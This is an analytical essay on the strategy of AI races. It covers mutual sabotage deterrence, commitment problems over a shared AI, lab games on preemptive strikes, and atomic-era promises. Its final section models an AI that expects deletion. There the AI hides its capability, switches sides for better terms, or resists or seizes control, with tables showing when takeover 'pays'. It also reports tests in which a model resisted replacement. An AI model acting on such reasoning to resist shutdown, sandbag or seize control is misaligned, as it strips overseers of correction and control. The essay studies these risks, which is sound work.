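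With a shared AI, B has to watch how A uses the system, because A's bid for decisive capability needs no large training run. The operator's records would show that use, if B could see them. If A cuts B off from the AI, B finds out as soon as its requests fail. Exclusion is therefore a clear red line but a late one, because A may already have the plans it needs.

Even with enough warning, B must be able to disable the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes options ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on infrastructure. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first.

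Several developments could make disruption harder. The United States might move its AI work into hardened underground sites or spread training across many places, although Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive enough to give China time to catch up. If training powerful models comes to require less computing power, future projects could also be smaller targets than the original MAIM argument assumed.

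A finished AI is even harder to stop than a training project. Attacking a half-trained system can waste months of work, but attacking the machines that run a finished one achieves little if the operator has a backup elsewhere. To remove a shared AI for good, B must reach every copy, just as A would have to after winning. If B can reach only some of the machines, it gains only time, and it must also expect A to cut off its access once the AI is running again.

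*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. If AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

Delaney points out that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside and would not have to resort to missiles. For a shared AI, that openness would also make the weights easier to steal, and a party with its own copy would have less reason to spare the original.

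### Would anyone believe the threat?

B's threat may fail to deter A even if B can carry it out. According to a RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a state loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or rivals sabotage it. The state might as well try to win. Suppose winning is worth 8 to A and having no superintelligence is worth 6, whether A gave it up or B destroyed it. If B stops A's bid with probability z, the bid is worth 8(1 − z) + 6z, which is more than 6 unless B is certain to succeed.

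Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat puts A at a disadvantage in other ways. A would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose a less alarming way to develop AI. If A ignored milder sabotage and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions and make stronger measures easier to justify. They don't believe a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

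The RAND objection is weaker for a shared AI because A already depends on the system it would put at risk. If A holds back, it keeps its ordinary use of the AI and gets 6. If B's strike would leave A with 3, a bid is worth 8(1 − z) + 3z, which is less than 6 when z is above 0.4. B's threat can therefore deter A without being certain to work.

However, A knows that B uses the AI and would hate to lose it, so B's threat may look like a bluff. The threat becomes more credible once A cuts B off, because B then has no access to protect and can still deprive A of the system. If A understood this, it might keep B connected for A's own safety, at least until it could defend the AI or had won.

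Fear of escalation may hold B back too. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons do much to discourage large, open attacks on either country's AI industry. But some limited or ambiguous attacks must carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. B's most believable threats are therefore likely to be the mild ones, which may also do the least damage to the AI.

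Delaney notes that the United States might not take Chinese threats seriously, since China took little action after many of its past "final warnings". Small acts of sabotage could show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate before a war. China could also offer to restrain its own AI work, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down. This offer would be important because Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own.

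According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney question whether a lead could be decisive when American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly widen the gap. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, B has less reason to strike, since a rival that stays close doesn't face domination. But B might still strike if its leaders find the recursion argument more convincing than Wildeford and Delaney do.

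### Making the AI hard to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They expect states to spy on each other's AI and prepare to disrupt it whatever theorists recommend. MAIM would add agreed escalation steps, discussions about red lines and ways for each side to inspect the other, so that a first act of sabotage need not lead straight to war. They see these arrangements as a route to treaties, since wary states won't accept limits on AI without a way to enforce them.

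Mazarr accepts that rivals may be tempted to strike but would rather make strikes pointless. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It includes mutual pledges not to attack AI development, better intelligence about rivals, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. States would disperse, conceal and harden their AI systems, and prepare the rest of society for accidents and attacks involving AI. He fears that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

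In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller similarly advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever path AGI development takes, not as a plan to win the race or slow it down. Root's finding that the possibility of preemptive strikes destabilises a race also gives some support to critics of sabotage.

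The choice between these strategies depends on which danger is more likely. If A's system is easy to attack, B may destroy it over a false alarm. If the system is almost invulnerable, B has no reason to attack it, but A can make its bid for decisive capability without fear of sabotage. Mazarr worries less about this second danger because he doubts that any state will gain absolute superiority in one leap. Someone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion has more reason to want the system to stay vulnerable.

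Resilience also has to benefit B. If only A's copy is well protected, B may think A is preparing to exclude it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr's plan avoids some of this danger because it combines resilience with reassurance. Defences for B's own networks would also reduce the harm B expects if A wins.

### Fear in laboratory games

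Experiments offer some evidence about whether people strike out of fear alone. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, paired players who accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earlier earnings, earned much less from then on and could no longer strike. The attacker's only material benefit was safety from attack.

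Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite. Abbink and colleagues, who later extended the game, report that fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike in some conditions. Mutual trust could greatly reduce the hostility.

The game was almost ideal for a first strike, which always worked and left the victim unable to retaliate. B could not count on either advantage, so the 80 per cent figure does not predict how states would behave. The finding shows that a rival may attack even when neither side wants to harm the other and both would earn more by staying at peace.

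Other experiments also suggest that fear of attack can lead people to strike first. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which neither side had an incentive to attack, yet the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of participants to strike first. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the game with 176 participants. A strike cost the attacker a little and the opponent more. Participants attacked out of fear but not out of spite, and they attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders.

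In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on this research, Simunovic concludes that people will pay to protect what they have left even when staying passive is clearly the better choice. However, the 2017 experiment used minimal groups, which experimenters created with arbitrary labels. Rival governments have real grievances, which could make spite matter more, but they also have advisers who might talk them out of a groundless attack.

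*Arms Races and Conflict* comes closer to a contest over technology because its players could arm themselves. In each of 12 rounds, they earned money and could spend one Australian dollar on a rocket. They could also spend A$1.50 on a strike, and a thirteenth round gave them a last chance to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If both had the same number, the strike ruined both players, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would never have bought rockets or attacked.

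Abbink and colleagues compared this basic game with three variations:

- **Unequal power:** one player began half a rocket ahead, so the two could never be equal. Strikes became dramatically more common.
- **Hidden arsenals:** neither player could see how many rockets the other had. Strikes became much rarer, although players did not buy significantly fewer rockets.
- **Trade:** players earned their money by bargaining with each other, and a strike ended the bargaining. Strikes became less likely, but costly arms races did not necessarily do so.

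The trade version most resembles a shared AI, because an attacker destroyed something that benefited both sides. The result supports the idea that continued access can deter a strike. It also suggests that this deterrence is limited, since players with good reason to keep the peace might still spend money preparing for war.

In the basic game, the stronger player could see from visible arsenals when it was safe to attack, and the weaker player could never attack successfully. The experiment therefore bears more directly on whether A would strike B than on whether B would sabotage A's AI, so the hidden arsenals count less against the transparency that MAIM's supporters want than they may seem to. B needs to see A's progress to avoid attacking over a false alarm, not to learn when an attack is safe.

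### Wargames and shifting power

In the wargame Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

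These sessions show that people who think through an AI race can choose preventive attack without being scripted to, but not how often a real government would. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start, and a game about transformative AI makes them take its power seriously from the beginning, which a sceptical government might not do.

The laboratory games above also leave out an important feature of the AI race, B's expectation that its position will get worse. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this in a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a rising power offered a declining power a deal, and the declining power either accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising power became more likely to win a fight, so the declining power had a reason to fight early.

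Smaller shifts in power produced fewer preventive wars. War was also less likely when players could communicate or dealt with each other repeatedly. High fighting costs almost eliminated war in some cases, depending on the rising power's opening offer. For a shared AI, the size of the shift is roughly how much exclusion would strengthen A relative to B. A gradual or partial loss of access might therefore be less dangerous than a sudden cut.

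Players in this experiment bargained over money and knew that power would shift, while B may be unsure whether A is gaining. A strike on a shared AI would also destroy part of what the two sides were bargaining over. Still, the game isolates the problem B faces before A wins: an offer that is attractive today may be worthless tomorrow. In the experiment, preventive wars were less common when the rising power could commit in advance.

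## Promises to keep the AI shared

B would have less reason to race, or to attack the AI, if it could rely on A's promise to keep the AI open after A wins. But A gains by breaking that promise once it has won, which is the commitment problem from the three-stage game.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon analysed the same difficulty between states. He asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state whose power is about to grow can't commit to not using it. Its rival may attack early, even if the two agree on who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. Fear of the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker can be reason enough, even if the rival expects no later attack. Before the First World War, for example, Russia might have liked to promise restraint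 in the Balkans after its army had grown, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar problem between humans and an AI whose power is growing.

### A promise that B cannot believe

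Suppose the shared AI will produce benefits worth 100, of which 10 come before A wins and 90 afterwards. While the two sides are still equal, B can break with A by racing as fast as it can or by attacking the AI. The conflict would destroy 20, leaving each side with an expected 40. If B waits and A wins, A can cut B off. B then stops doing useful work with the AI, which wastes 10 of the later benefits. Of the remaining 80, A gets 70 and B gets 10.

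| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| They share equally throughout | 50 | 50 |
| B breaks with A now | 40 | 40 |
| They share equally until A wins, then A cuts B off | 75 | 15 |
| A gives B the first 10, then as much as A would willingly leave it | 70 | 30 |

Both sides prefer equal sharing to a conflict. But once A has won, it gets 45 of the later benefits if it keeps its promise to share the AI and 70 if it breaks it. B therefore expects to end up with 15 and breaks with A now. Each side gets 40, when each would have gotten 50 if B could have believed A's promise.

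A could try to persuade B to wait by giving it all of the first 10. After winning, however, A would never accept less than 70, because it can get that much by cutting B off. A can therefore credibly leave B at most 20, which brings B's total to 30, still less than 40.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. Here A's amount grows by 30, from 40 to 70, while peace saves only 20. In Powell's model of war between patient states, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to cause a war if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. A decisive strategic advantage could easily shift the chance by more than that.

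The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A grew stronger in stages, and A's gain at each stage was smaller than what peace would save, A could compensate B at every stage. A slow contest over a shared AI may therefore leave room for bargaining that a sudden breakthrough would not.

The example also shows how strong a remedy has to be. If A offers B the first 10 and then 30 of the later benefits, B gets 40 and gains nothing by breaking away. A keeps 60 of the later benefits but would get 70 by cutting B off, so any penalty above 10 would make the offer credible, as long as A couldn't escape the penalty after winning. A promise of equal shares would need a penalty above 25.

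Breaking an ordinary promise is unlikely to hurt A enough to deter it. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a state that AI has made rich and dominant. A's leaders may also change, or the same leaders may want more once they can have it. A sacrifice made before A wins proves little, because an aggressive A would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, and so would be willing to make the same sacrifice. Voters may not punish a broken promise that benefits their own country, and foreign governments may have no way to punish a winner.

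The same paper suggests that reassurance is easier when B is unsure that A can gain a decisive advantage, that the advantage would last or that A would abuse it. In the example, B does better to wait for equal shares if it thinks the chance of being cut off is below about 29 per cent. A therefore doesn't have to remove all of B's fears, and modest measures might be enough even if they would not reassure a rival certain of defeat.

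### Keys and copies

A could give other countries the means to stop the AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that several countries could hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres required four messages, any six countries could halt the AI by withholding theirs, but no country could do so alone. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from the US government. It could also protect B from exclusion, although A, with its own key, would need only three loyal allies with keys to keep the AI running.

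The control could also be built into the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that accepts a change to its rules only if the required parties have signed it. An operator might avoid a stricter rule by not installing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses having the rules expire, so that everyone has to stay up to date, and keeping a baseline set of rules to fall back on. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

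After A wins, the strength of such a veto depends on how much A still needs the AI. Suppose 15 of the 70 that A gets by cutting B off comes from continuing to run the AI. If B and its partners can halt the machines, cutting B off brings A only 55, less than the 60 it would get by keeping its promise. But if A has already turned the AI's best ideas into weapons, perhaps only 5 depends on the machines. Cutting B off then brings A 65 even if the machines are halted, so the veto no longer deters A.

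A would probably try to defeat the veto before breaking its promise. If the data centres are on its territory, it might replace the guarded chips or copy the weights to ordinary chips, and it could ask the AI for help. The veto is harder to defeat if important machines are abroad, because A would have to capture them intact.

The parties might instead train the AI to refuse to help any of them dominate the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives reasons to doubt that this could provide a guarantee. Developers can't yet make an AI refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the training. An AI that refused to design weapons might still help build a successor that didn't refuse.

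A copy of the weights gives B something more durable than a veto, because A can't cut B off from it. Fearon observes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving its rival some of the sources of its strength. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory allowed others to make compensating gains.

The copy must also be useful to B after a defeat. If A could dictate terms after winning, B would get only what it could secure on its own. In the example, that is 10 without a copy, and a copy would have to raise it to 30 for B to be content to wait. B would need the chips, staff and physical security to make that possible. Copies could also be stolen or misused.

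### Inspections, forfeits and shares

Inspections can show B that A is breaking its promise, but they don't punish A. They are useful mainly before the win, when B can still respond. After the win, B may already know that A has broken its promise by the time an inspector reports it. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help to overwhelm it, and that there are no capable systems it doesn't know about. The first task may be easier with a shared AI, since B can test it. The second is no easier, because A may be using the shared AI to build a private successor.

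A forfeit adds a penalty. Under one of David Tan's proposals in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whoever deploys an AI would first have to place money with an independent custodian, and would lose it for deploying an unsafe system. This breaks the cancellation in his model, where a catastrophe that hurts both players equally doesn't affect when they deploy. If the loser gets no share of the prize, players deploy when the AI's value reaches

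(I + (1 − p)F) / p,

where I is the leader's investment, p is the chance that the AI is aligned and F is the forfeit. Tan finds that F must be 2D, twice the harm that a catastrophe does to each player, before they wait as long as would be best for the two of them together. With the earlier numbers (I = 10, p = 0.5 and D = 100), the forfeit would be 200, and it would raise the value at which players deploy from 20 to 220.

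Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, which commits a winner to distribute part of its gains. The players then wait equally long if the loser's share is

S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D).

With the same numbers, this is 50/110, or about 45 per cent. The required share gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse.

At a value of 220, both sides break even under prize-sharing, but with the forfeit each still expects to lose 50 and deploys only because following would be no better. Tan counts both remedies as closing the "suicide region", but the forfeit closes it only when measured by the players' combined payoff, leaving out the forfeited money. He also accepts that nobody could post a forfeit of twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller forfeits would still help, since one of 20 would raise the value at which players deploy from 20 to 40.

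Tan's forfeit is a penalty for unsafe deployment, so A and B would need a separate one for cutting off a partner. After A wins the race, either forfeit would restrain it only if A could neither seize the money nor do without it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests placing computer chips in escrow instead. A could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its word. To strike B without losing the chips, A would have to strike the host at the same time. Unlike a cash deposit with a repayment date, the chips could stay in escrow indefinitely. But if A later built many more chips at home, the ones abroad might no longer be worth enough to restrain it.

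Prize-sharing runs into the commitment problem because the winner must hand over the loser's share when nobody may be able to force it to. In the worked example, A could credibly leave B only 20 of the later 90, about 22 per cent. If B expected that share in Tan's model, the players would deploy at a value of 36, far short of 220. Tan assumes that a treaty can guarantee the share, so his condition specifies how much the winner must give up, but not how to enforce the transfer.

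Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to give powerful people inside A a reason to insist on payment. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell, and the companies could place data centres and model weights abroad to make seizure harder. The plan relies on existing property law and corporate structures, which Bostrom trusts more than an institution invented for AGI. If politicians and business leaders in the host country also owned shares, they would lose money if their government broke its promises.

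This changes A's motives more than its abilities. The remedy could still work after A beat B if A's rulers still depended on their own investors, courts and officials. It would be much weaker if the AI let a small group rule without them. Ownership also doesn't guarantee access. Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict AI sales for security reasons, and that rivals might therefore continue their own projects even if they trusted it to respect their shares. In the example, a 20 per cent holding would entitle B to 18 of the later benefits, less than the 30 it would need to be willing to wait. Bostrom claims only that wide ownership would make rivals somewhat less desperate than a closed national project would.

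### Trading knowledge for restraint

A promise may last longer if the leader gains something by keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which a leader shares technology and a laggard stays out of the race.

In each period, both states decide whether to do research. Research costs money and may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery at the frontier might be the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser keeps losing. A state with an ordinary discovery gets its whole benefit unless the other state has it too, in which case each gets half.

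Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to the research they would have done without it. While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

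The deal can fail if the gap is too small, because a laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and would rather race. It can also fail if the gap is too large, because the leader then has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both sides accept the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind refuses it, as does a leader three or more ahead.

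This "Goldilocks effect" doesn't always occur. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own. If accidents are harmful enough, even a distant leader may share its technology to keep the laggard out of research. The middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep a laggard working after it has no hope of winning, but not so valuable that the leader always prefers to keep them to itself. Surprisingly, high stakes can encourage sharing. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's continuing loss from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader refused to share at any gap, because it no longer feared losing the race enough.

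Paying the laggard in cash can be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. The leader continues to make discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research before that point. The leader foresees that too, and the deal can unravel back to the start. A single large payment also fails, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing. In some cases, though, only cash would work.

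For A and B, the gap would be the difference in what they know about using the AI strategically. If they have used the same system for equally long, the gap may be so small that B would rather try to win. Access to a hosted AI may also resemble cash more than knowledge, because it gives B useful answers but may not teach B enough to continue without A. B's threat to resume the race would then weaken with time. Giving B training, methods and eventually weights would preserve that threat for longer.

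Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes work even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. But their model ends at the breakthrough, so the loser keeps the benefits of everything it has learned and the winner has no later chance to take them away. The model therefore shows how A could have a reason to share until it wins, but doesn't address whether it would share afterwards.

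Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The nuclear powers already had their weapons when they made this bargain, so it offers some evidence that a state can keep the dangerous uses of a technology for itself and continue to share the harmless ones. But none of the nuclear powers had a decisive advantage over all the others. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge a dispute about whether the United States saw the treaty as a trade. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

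### Two atomic promises

In 1946, the United States cut Britain off from the atomic technology they had developed together. Scientists in Britain had concluded early in the Second World War that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Britain later joined its work to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed not to use the weapon against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. An aide-mémoire they signed at Hyde Park in September 1944 promised full military and commercial collaboration after the defeat of Japan, unless both governments agreed to end it.

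Roosevelt died in April 1945, and by August the United States had used the bomb and Japan had surrendered. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which severely restricted sharing nuclear information with other countries and made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress had known nothing of the wartime agreements. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders had known that the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

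Both problems that *Demonstrating Restraint* describes were present. The United States no longer needed British scientists, and the people now making its decisions had not made the promise. Britain could not enforce the agreements, but its scientists remembered much of what they had learned in America, and it tested its own bomb in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States amended the Act and resumed close nuclear cooperation. Britain's knowledge was worth more than the written promise, as Stafford and Trager's model would suggest.

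The case is only a partial guide to A and B. The two countries remained allies, and the United States did not use force to stop Britain from rebuilding what it had lost. Congress passed the Act partly out of fear of Soviet spies, after the exposure of a spy ring in Canada, and not only to protect an advantage over Britain. And because the agreements were secret, the episode is better evidence about private promises between leaders than about a public treaty that a legislature has approved.

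The United States offered international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

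The two superpowers disagreed about the order of these steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishment while the United States still had its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks, then work out the controls. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first and trust a promise about the next step. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

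A winner that offered to place a shared AI under international control would face the same question about who holds the AI during the transition. Small, simultaneous steps might help, with the winner handing over one key, for example, each time B admits inspectors to another data centre. The failure of 1946 doesn't show that such a scheme would fail. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme and might have rejected any plan that opened his country to inspectors. He also expected to have his own bomb soon, while a B that had truly lost would have no such prospect and might accept much worse terms.

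## When the AI itself expects to be removed

A capable AI with goals of its own could foresee that A may delete it after winning. "Goals" here means only that the AI's behaviour consistently pushes towards some result, whether or not it feels anything. The AI can't finish most tasks once it has been deleted, so the prospect of removal gives it a reason to behave differently before A wins. A's promises to B overlook this because they treat the AI as a machine that A can keep, share or delete without any reaction from it.

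Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which its model Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and argued for its continued existence. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but it turned to what the company calls concerning behaviour when the scenario left no ethical option. These tests show that a model can act to avoid replacement, but they don't measure how common this would be in ordinary use.

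The AI might respond by withholding help. If A's victory would lead to its removal and a stalemate would not, the AI does best when nobody wins, so it has a reason to give A weaker plans than it could. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* analyses a similar motive. In its model, humans would halt an AI they recognised as highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare, they hide their ability whenever hiding loses them less than (1 − η)V, where V is the value of continuing to run and η is the chance that tests detect the concealment. With V at 10 and η at 0.7, that threshold is 3. An AI that shares its operators' aims may also value continuing to run, so concealment would not prove hostility.

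A shared AI could also bargain with both sides, favouring B if B offered to keep it running. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, notes that rival human groups might compete for an AI's loyalty, and that their offers could persuade even a fairly well-aligned AI to switch sides. But B's offer is no more reliable than A's, because B would face the same decision about whether to remove the AI if it won.

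### When resisting pays

Saklakov's main model covers open resistance. The AI earns 1 in every period it runs, and it values a reward one period away at γ times an immediate one. In each period there is a chance p that humans shut it down for good. If it cooperates, its expected total is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it instead seizes control at a one-off cost C, nobody can ever shut it down, and its total is

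γ / (1 − γ) − C.

The table uses a γ of 0.99, so a takeover is worth 99 before its cost. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The last column is instead based on the assumptions that a takeover can fail, that an attempt has no cost, and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing.

| Chance of removal per period | Value of cooperating | A sure takeover pays if it costs less than | A free attempt pays if its chance of success is above |
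|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| Certain after this period | 1 | 98 | 1% |

An AI that faces a small risk of removal has a lot to lose by resisting, but one that is sure A will delete it next period would resist even with very little chance of success. The result also depends on the AI's patience and values. An AI with γ at 0.5 would not accept any loss for a takeover, even if it had an even chance of being removed in each period. If harming or disobeying people is itself a large enough loss to the AI, C is so high that resisting is never worthwhile.

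### The confrontation game

Humans can respond to these incentives too. In Saklakov's confrontation game, the human side either trusts the AI or strikes first by shutting it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. For most of the outcomes, Saklakov gives only a ranking, so the numbers below are largely invented. The AI's payoffs against a trusting A come from the formulas above, with p at 1 per cent and C at 60.

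| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusts** | A gets 8, AI gets 50 | A gets 0, AI gets 39 |
| **A strikes first** | A gets 5, AI gets 0 | A gets 2, AI gets 5 |

The game has two equilibria. In one, A trusts and the AI cooperates, and neither gains by switching. In the other, A strikes and the AI fights, and each would do worse by holding back alone. The peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI gets less from fighting an A that trusts it than from cooperating. Here it gets 39 from fighting and 50 from cooperating. If C were 20, it would get 79 from fighting. A would foresee this and strike first, so conflict would be the only equilibrium.

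Even when peace is possible, each side needs some confidence in the other. With these numbers, the AI cooperates if it thinks A is more than 31 per cent likely to trust it, and A trusts the AI if it thinks the AI is more than 40 per cent likely to cooperate. A may find that likelihood hard to judge. Saklakov argues that working out whether a complex AI would gain by fighting could require more computation than anyone can perform.

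A planned removal also gives the humans a reason to break the peace, a case Saklakov does not consider. In his model, humans lose by shutting down a cooperative AI because they give up its help. But suppose that A has won and wants to keep the AI from B, so that A's payoff for deleting a cooperative AI is 9 instead of 5. A then does better by striking, whatever the AI does, and the AI, expecting this, fights. The AI can't prevent the strike by cooperating, because A strikes to keep it from B. Peace would require either a secure way to deny B access to the AI, so that A no longer wanted to remove it, or an AI that did not mind being removed.

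### Why a deal has to come early

The AI could offer to help A win if A promised to keep it running afterwards. This deal has a commitment problem on both sides because A needs the AI less after winning, and the AI needs humans less as it becomes more capable.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concentrates on the second shift. It identifies two kinds of human leverage over an AI that doesn't care about people. One is the AI's dependence, d, the fraction of its output that it would lose without human labour and infrastructure. The other is c, the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of the AI's output. Let x be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will leave them that share only if

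x < d + c.

Suppose x is 0.2, d is 0.6 and c is 0.1. Humans then have leverage of 0.7, well above x. Later, robots take over most of the work humans did, and d falls to 0.1. The AI also produces ten times as much, so the same damage is a smaller share of its output and c falls to 0.01. Leverage is now 0.11, which is below x, and the deal fails. In this model, greater capability does not by itself reduce dependence. The paper assumes that dependence will fall as AI improves, which could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing.

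Like B facing a rising A, humans who expect to lose power to the AI may stop its development while they can, even if both sides would gain by continuing. A credible promise from the AI could prevent this, but a late promise would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might outthink whoever enforces it. The paper therefore recommends setting up such commitments while humans can still halt the AI.

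For A, the AI's own leverage also matters, and it is probably greatest just before victory. The paper mentions that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. It uses this example to warn humans, but a winner's AI would be in the same position as the horses if the winner no longer needed it.

### Legal rights as a commitment

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using law to make cooperation credible. They model humans and a misaligned AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Threatening an AI with punishment adds little deterrence, since it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

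Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would fail as a remedy. In their example, the right transfers to the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 that a human attacker would get. The AI then prefers obeying for 1,500 to fighting for 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it for 3,500 to leaving it alone for 3,000. But if humans got only 3,999 from attacking an AI that didn't fight back, no transfer would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AI would also expect humans to repeal the right, because they lose something whenever they honour it. A winner with a strong motive to remove the AI would be especially tempted to repeal it.

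Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine design, but not a contract not to destroy the other party, because afterwards there might be no claimant or no court. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a successful attack, which is worth 5,000. Each side would then have future trade to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This is reasonable support for the general idea that trade discourages conflict, though the studies concern human societies.

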